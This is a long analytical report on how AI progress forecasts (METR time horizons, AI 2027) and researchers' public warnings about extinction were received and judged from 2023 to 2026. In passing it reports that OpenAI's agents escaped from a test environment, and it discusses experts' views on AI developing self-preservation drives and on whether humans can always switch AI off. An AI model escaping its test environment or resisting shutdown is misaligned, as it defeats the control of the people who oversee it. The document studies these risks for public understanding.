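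In March 2025 the best AI model could finish tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, and this time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Had the seven-month rate continued from March 2025, the horizon would have been only about six hours.

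The individual estimates are rough. Opus 4.5's confidence interval ran from under three hours to over twelve. Of the 31 longest tasks in METR's January 2026 set, only five had completion times measured with people, and METR estimated the times for the rest. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that even a rough estimate can be a reason to change a forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, but in March she called her forecast much too conservative.

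Outsiders have rerun METR's time horizon analysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Officials can take the trend's direction and approximate speed seriously, but any particular number of hours is too uncertain to build a plan on.

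The more serious criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections with data OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. Extending METR's trend with a broader index of test scores gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times what OpenAI's internal data showed, which would put the real figure at about 12 minutes. The gap is too large to ignore, even though the 26.7 hours was a projection and not a METR measurement, and readers objected that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for the models.

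METR's own results support part of this. In November it added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of the findings. Models designed new AI tests, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why a repeated measurement persuades

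Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that a Google DeepMind engineer described the METR chart as many people's introduction to the case that AI matters. The chart is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, and the report's advisers include sceptics. No one has surveyed officials on whether the chart changed their minds, but there are good reasons to think it might have.

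Readers can accept that a model finished a task without accepting anyone's ethics or estimate of extinction risk. METR repeats the procedure as new models come out, so it cannot report only the dramatic results, and a slowdown would show up on the same chart. It publishes its analysis code and data, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake of its own. Some of its staff, such as Cotra, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, come from the networks that critics in Washington distrust. But a critic who suspects bias can recompute the results, as Fithian did.

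The critics also engage with METR's methods. Naam thinks the chart misleads people about real work, but he praised METR for trying to fix this. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, called the new judgement tasks a welcome change. Sceptics and people worried about AI can therefore argue about how to improve a test, which is more productive than arguing about whose intuition on extinction is better.

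The chart cannot show that more capable AI is dangerous, so an official can accept all of its data and conclude that the country should build AI faster.

### Behind the company's door

METR can test public models on its own, but it needs a company's permission to study progress inside the company. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that any figure from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the acceleration.

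Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose the removals. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Naam called the removal irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but thought them acceptable in exchange for the report. He also suggested that Congress demand the full version.

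The main advantage of METR's public chart is that readers can recompute the result. The redactions prevent that here, so readers have to trust METR's competence and honesty, as they would with any other adviser. METR also depends on the company's goodwill for future access, which gives it a reason to be gentle. In its favour, METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected substantial acceleration. That makes the finding somewhat more credible than if it had confirmed what the team already believed.

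### *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of AI progress is *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. It follows a fictional company month by month as its AI takes over the company's research, and in one of the two endings AI exterminates humanity. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated American controls on chip exports and models that reason step by step. His co-author Eli Lifland had led the rankings in a forecasting programme at RAND. This was a better record than that of most commentators on AI, but readers noticed the 2021 scenario largely because it had turned out well, so it is weaker evidence of skill than a forecast singled out before the outcome was known.

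*AI 2027* reached senior officials. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the website of the AI Futures Project, which he leads. The Trump administration still continued to oppose strict regulation of AI.

The sharpest criticism concerned the mathematics behind the dates. The authors had extended METR's horizons with a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less. Then infinitely many doublings fit into

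4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months,

whether the horizon starts at a minute or a day. A blogger known as titotal objected that a model like this produces an early date almost regardless of the data. The authors later conceded much of the problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed "huge weaknesses" in the method. Nobody knows what horizon would mean that AI can replace programmers, and experts disagree on whether the trend should curve upwards at all. The three added other methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

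Early results also went against the scenario. In August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) found GPT-5 well behind the scenario's schedule. Later results were more favourable.

| *AI 2027*'s prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by the end of August 2025 | About 75% |
| An 80% time horizon of about four hours at the end of 2025, as read from its graph | Models passed three hours in April 2026 |
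| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
| AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast by around April 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic implies this by autumn 2026 |

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, making it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers charity, and chose which forecasts to score, though he included his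 own failed forecasts.

### Reading the revisions

The title *AI 2027* caused trouble from the start because the scenario showed its authors' most likely course of events, not their median date. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there may still be an even chance that the event comes after 2030. By the end of 2025 Kokotajlo had pushed his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers back to late 2029. Journalists described this as a retreat, and the authors replied in January 2026 that they had never been confident of 2027, as summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

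In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast earlier again, to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) opened with a reminder that the group had promised to update "in both directions". In August he gave an even chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now thought that such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Using METR's figure of a doubled pace and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, they estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's August model,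 the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

Reactions depended partly on what people expected from a forecaster. A sympathetic reader sees authors who publish their numbers, explain each change and admit that their model failed, while an unsympathetic one sees a date that went from 2027 to 2029 and back within two years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the November change but complained that forecasters should have made a large part of it months earlier. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and feared that some people were overreacting. Naam thought the group should have moved its forecast the other way. He called its members honest and smart, so in the terms of the trust model he was questioning their forecasts rather than their integrity.

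Changing a forecast is not in itself a fault. Forecasters who expect their estimate to be earlier next year should move it earlier now, so good revisions should be hard to predict and should go both ways. By that test, the group's record is better than that of someone who moves their predicted date for disaster a year later every year. But the size of the November change is a problem for officials, because a forecast that can move this far in three months is a poor basis for a five-year programme. The change also relied heavily on one estimate with a wide range and redacted evidence. Several other people shortened their forecasts after reading the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

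### The fear of crying wolf

In 2023, after prominent scientists and company leaders had warned the public that AI could cause human extinction, one existential-risk researcher worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. He thought powerful AI was probably more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. The politicians who had taken the warnings seriously would look silly just as the real danger was approaching and their support mattered most. He advised colleagues to say plainly that nobody knew the date, to avoid triumphalism, and to work with researchers studying AI's present harms, who might appear to have been right.

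Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if dangerous AI was decades away, so the warnings would look more reasonable with time. The researcher agreed that this was a strong counter-argument. A third view was that impressive AI would make people less worried, because they would use it every day and find it harmless. On this view, if the public did turn against AI, it would be over jobs or misinformation, and that backlash might not lead to safer systems.

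The first reply has held up well on capabilities. Time horizons have grown faster than their earlier trend, and Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026. Hardly anyone now says that people were exaggerating in 2023 when they predicted rapid progress. The researcher's own assumption of ten years or more looks much less safe to rely on than it did.

None of this confirms the warning about extinction. Test scores have not refuted the superforecasters in the tournament, or sceptics who in 2023 expected AI to advance quickly and stay under control. Rapid progress has made the warning more urgent if it is right, and has removed one common reason for dismissing it.

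The November forecasts revive the old worry about crying wolf, now with a shorter deadline. Suppose *AI 2027* is perfectly calibrated and the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60%. It still has a 40% chance of looking wrong, just as most honest asteroid warnings end in a miss. *AI 2027* also assumes no deliberate slowdown, but the forecasters are asking for one. If governments and companies do slow down, 2028 will begin without such an AI, and critics will be able to cite that as proof of another false alarm.

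## Public warnings by AI researchers, 2023–2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the signers had helped to build modern AI, which gave readers more reason to listen to them than to a philosopher or a campaigner. The statement also made one researcher worry about crying wolf.

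### The one-sentence statement

Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks, also signed. Hinton had left Google that month to speak more freely. Yann LeCun, who shared the award and led AI research at Meta, did not sign. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its staff verified signatures by email or personal contact, and none of Meta's leaders signed.

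The Center for AI Safety kept its May 2023 statement on extinction risk short so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign it. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed that letter, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. An executive who opposed a pause could still agree with the later statement that extinction was worth preventing.

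The Center for AI Safety also hoped its *Statement on AI Risk* would create "common knowledge" among researchers of how many experts were worried about the most severe risks. It wrote in the preamble that people can find it difficult to voice such concerns. A researcher who has worried only in private takes less of a risk by speaking after Hinton and Altman have spoken. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders.

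The 2023 statement was so short that someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it. The signers did not explain how AI would kill everyone or what governments should do about it. Carl Sagan had tied his warning about nuclear winter to a specific number of warheads, which gave his critics something to attack. The 2023 statement was harder to attack, but it also gave officials less to act on.

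### What surveys of AI researchers found

Surveys can include researchers who did not sign public statements. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, had been surveying authors at major AI conferences since 2016. Her team's 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that a majority gave at least a 5% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Between 38% and 51% gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on which of four questions they answered.

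*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one of those questions had 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Half of the answers were 5% or lower, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to produce that mean. A headline that gives only the median hides how widely researchers disagreed.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) objected to the whole approach in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, noting that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and arguing that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a similar complaint about the question's framing. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics had misunderstood the method and underestimated how robust it was.

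O'Donovan's team at University College London emailed researchers who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. In answer to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the closely related problem of alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Only 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

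| Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 authors at AI conferences, 2023 | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 1,580 authors at AI conferences, 2024 | The same outcome | More than half said at least 10% |
| 4,260 authors of AI papers, 2024 | The one thing that most worries them | 3% named existential risk |
| Audience at a public event at Harvard | An adapted version of the 2023 question | Mean 50.5% before the event |
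| 59 leaders in AI safety, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

The results from Grace and from O'Donovan are compatible. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. By Huw Price's reasoning about catastrophes, a 5% chance would be far too high to ignore even if nobody ranked extinction as their top worry. Either survey could also have missed many people's views. Only about 5% of the researchers O'Donovan's team invited completed its survey.

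The table also shows how much the result depends on who answers. People who choose to attend a discussion of AI and extinction are more worried than the average researcher. A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain beliefs, had given them memos arguing for those beliefs, and had then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders.

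### Does skill in machine learning confer authority?

Critics of these surveys and critics of the sceptics have both argued that a person can be excellent at building AI without knowing whether it will kill everyone. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested how much AI experts know about the arguments about existential risk. Field invited 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded.

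The respondents' answers fell into two clusters. Some experts regarded AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others expected advanced AI to act as an agent and develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Only 21% of all respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well. This is the idea that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

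In Field's survey, the people who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought that humans could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. He quoted the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compared AI researchers judging safety to software developers judging cybersecurity.

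In Ballantyne's terms, an expert in image recognition may be trespassing whether they dismiss the danger or sign a statement about extinction. The safety researchers in Field's sample knew somewhat less about advanced machine learning than other respondents did, so each group lacked some of the other's knowledge.

Field's evidence for his explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts to read, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why AI might be hard to control, but none clearly changed opinions. The texts took only a few minutes to read, but one would expect a larger effect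 if ignorance were the main obstacle. The sample also included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study.

The experts agreed on more than their public disagreements suggest. 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that people overstated those risks, so at least 20% held both views. 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about, but progress over the past two years has made that objection much weaker.

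A warning that AI could cause human extinction combines several claims. Expertise in machine learning is most relevant to how capable AI will become, somewhat relevant to whether training can produce systems with unwanted goals, and much less relevant to whether armies, companies and governments would notice such a system and stop it. Hinton's Turing Award is a good reason to listen to him about how capable AI will become, but a weaker reason to accept his estimate of the risk of extinction.

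### The employees' letter and a resignation

The warnings of 2026 came from people who could describe what was happening inside AI companies. On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter. They asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" the development of AI, but did not ask their own employers to stop first. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

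On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build such systems.

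Several of Coxon's former colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building AI.

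Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within days, and paddo counted 169 million by 13 September. Better-known people had said much the same and drawn far less attention. Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI's safety culture when he resigned in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on the COVID estimates before leading a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which had about a million views.

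Lichtenberg offers two explanations. The first is that the public was already angry with the industry. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Opposition had become the majority view only in February and March, around the time Sharma resigned. The second is an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right, or even that people believed him.

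Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate to support the same bill. The effect of Coxon's posts is hard to separate from that of the July escape, which had already prompted legislation.

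Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, reported in mid-September that President Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. Two weeks later, Trump nevertheless signed the voluntary accord with the companies.

### The accusation of a coordinated campaign

Some people suspected almost at once that Coxon's posts were part of a plan. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes how the researcher Parker Thayer traced who had shared them in the first few minutes. Thayer found accounts of people known for warning about extinction, many of them connected to the same funders. He called the affair the start of a sophisticated operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion", and thought it suspicious that Sanders's bill was so close. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called it a "psy op" that others had prepared for a long time.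 According to Axios, Musk nevertheless backed Amodei's call that month to slow AI development.

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, accepted in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon seemed sincere. But he said Coxon had belonged to effective altruist circles and feared AI before taking either job, and he thought Coxon had timed his warning with help from that network.

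Citing unnamed sources, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) reported that a public relations firm representing prominent AI safety figures had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with any outside organisation. One source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another well-known campaigner, to coincide with Coxon's resignation.

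The early sharing is weak evidence of planning, because people who fear AI would have shared such a post within minutes anyway. The timing of Sanders's bill is also weak evidence, since he had been working on it for some time and almost any week in 2026 was close to some event in AI policy. Interviews booked in advance would be much better evidence, because only someone who knew that the resignation was coming could have arranged them. If Coxon made a false denial, that would also be a reason to doubt his honesty.

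Even a planned campaign would not change the substance of Coxon's warning. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, and his admission that the company has no plan does not depend on who booked Coxon's interviews. Goertzel's point about Coxon's earlier beliefs matters more. Readers who thought Coxon had been shocked by what he found at work would have treated his resignation as new evidence from an insider. Because he was already worried when he joined, it gives them less reason to change their minds.

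### Do the warnings serve the companies?

The broader accusation concerns the companies themselves. Most versions share the same structure:

1. Leaders of AI companies warn that their products could cause human extinction.
2. The warnings benefit the companies.
3. The leaders give the warnings in order to obtain this benefit.
4. The public should therefore disregard the warnings.

Nobody disputes that leaders of AI companies warn that AI could destroy humanity. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three accounts of how the companies might benefit from these warnings. The warnings may be hype that leads customers and investors to expect that software capable of destroying humanity will also be good at office work. They may distract people from harms AI is already causing. Or they may lead to regulatory capture, in which a few large companies obtain rules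 that their smaller rivals cannot meet.

The claim that the warnings are hype is somewhat plausible for a company like Anthropic that was preparing to sell shares. But investors can look at revenue and test scores, and an employee's public admission that his company has no plan for controlling its product seems unlikely to attract them. American polling offers little support for the claim that the warnings distract people from other AI risks. In September 2026, after weeks of headlines about extinction, more people still worried about humans misusing AI than about AI agents acting by themselves.

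Regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. If an outside audit cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by September, but 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. The companies also spend money on politics. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Anthropic set up a bipartisan political committee funded by its employees. But a rule that applies only to the largest models leaves small companies alone, and slowing down the leaders would give everyone behind them time to catch up.

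Alexander mainly argues against inferring researchers' motives from who benefits from their warnings. He says first that experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned, citing Grace's 2024 survey of mostly academic researchers. Bengio had no major AI company backing him when he began to campaign. Others risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic.

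Alexander also shows that some leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with the campaigner Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, he described his safety work and said he hoped AI organisations could cooperate as their number grew. Alexander adds that corporate plots of this kind would be very stupid.

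The 2013 debate is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to help Anthropic. It cannot show how he chooses the timing and wording of his warnings now, since a sincere person can still prefer rules that suit his company. Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" has weaker support. He cites surveys showing that many academics are worried, but he does not compare academics with company staff. He calls Hinton unaffiliated, although Hinton had only just left Google. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has also publicly taken a side in the argument.

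Groups described as "unaffiliated" can also have ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, who helps fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have together supported many of the groups that warn about AI, and both are investors in Anthropic. Crozier (2026) based a *Washington Examiner* investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, on these ties. From the other side of American politics, Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* observed that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are everywhere, both in the companies and among the people warning about AI.

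A researcher funded by an Anthropic investor has a stake in the company's fortunes, even if they are independent of its managers. Moskovitz and Tallinn would reply that they invested to steer a company that promised to be more careful than OpenAI. Tallinn's record gives this some support, because he was funding the field years before Anthropic existed. Financial ties to investors are a good reason to discount what grantees say in Anthropic's favour, but a much weaker reason to discount a grantee's claim that the company is gambling with people's lives, since an investor loses money if the public believes it.

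Even if the rest of the argument is right, a profit motive does not justify disregarding the warnings. A drug company that profits from warning about a disease may still be correct that the disease is dangerous. Its warning is weaker evidence, so people should look for sources who do not profit. In AI, these include Bengio and many academics in Grace's surveys, although they often rely on the same few arguments.

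### Who may speak for safety?

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published another short statement for people to sign, this time calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the center's 2023 statement. The new one accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

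The signers disagreed about AI at least as much as those of 2023. They ranged from safety researchers, who want development to slow down, to accelerationists, who want it to go faster. They included the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted predictions of an AI catastrophe. People with opposite views of the danger can agree that Anthropic should not present itself as the safe choice. Those who think superintelligence will kill everyone can resent the company for building it, while those who think the danger is imaginary can resent it for frightening people and asking for regulation.

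In the trust model's terms, the signers questioned Anthropic's integrity. Few people doubt its ability, and its staff know more about its models than any outsider does. The company's defence, which Coxon described and rejected, is that stopping alone would leave the most advanced AI to developers who worry less. This may be true, but every company in a race can make the same argument, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is racing reluctantly.

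The dispute is also about legitimacy. Politicians and journalists often turn to Anthropic about AI safety, which gives one company a large part in deciding what safety means. The signers wanted to take that role away from the company. Their declaration also counts against the simplest charge of company interest, that safety groups act as Anthropic's publicists, because one of the best-known groups attacked the company shortly before its planned public share offering.

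### What the public believes

Americans were worried about AI well before Coxon resigned. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release cited a poll in which 61% said that AI threatened humanity's future. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The polls asked different questions, so the two figures do not show a trend.

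The newer question is also worded so broadly that someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI could potentially threaten survival. Only 38% of respondents were very concerned. When the pollsters asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so by themselves.

The Quinnipiac poll gives a rough measure of the September warnings' effect. About 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from the university's March poll. The widely read resignation therefore had little effect on that opinion, although it may have changed how people thought about extinction.

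Eighty-six percent of respondents said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and only 9% disagreed. On the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Agreeing with a warning in a poll is easier than acting on it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised study of 3,467 British adults who read about different harms from AI. Human extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. About 300 people attended a London protest in February 2026 by PauseAI, which campaigns about extinction, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls that Lichtenberg cites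 found at least 71% of Americans opposed to a data centre in their area. Campaigners may prompt more action by talking about electricity bills, but legislators who respond will not necessarily do anything about extinction.

Few polls directly measure trust in AI scientists. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania compared American opinions of different groups of scientists in surveys from 2023 to 2025. Respondents viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they thought AI scientists' work had unintended consequences. They doubted the scientists' prudence more than their competence. This makes it harder for researchers to warn about AI, because the public may not distinguish them from the people who build it, and they are often the same people.

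Trust in the companies is lower still. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"), and only 3% had a lot. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% of respondents both had that concern and had little or no trust in those leaders. So people can accept a warning while distrusting a group that gives it. Some may distrust the leaders because they believe the warning and see the same leaders still building AI. The poll did not measure whether they would trust an academic, a government tester or an employee who had resigned more.
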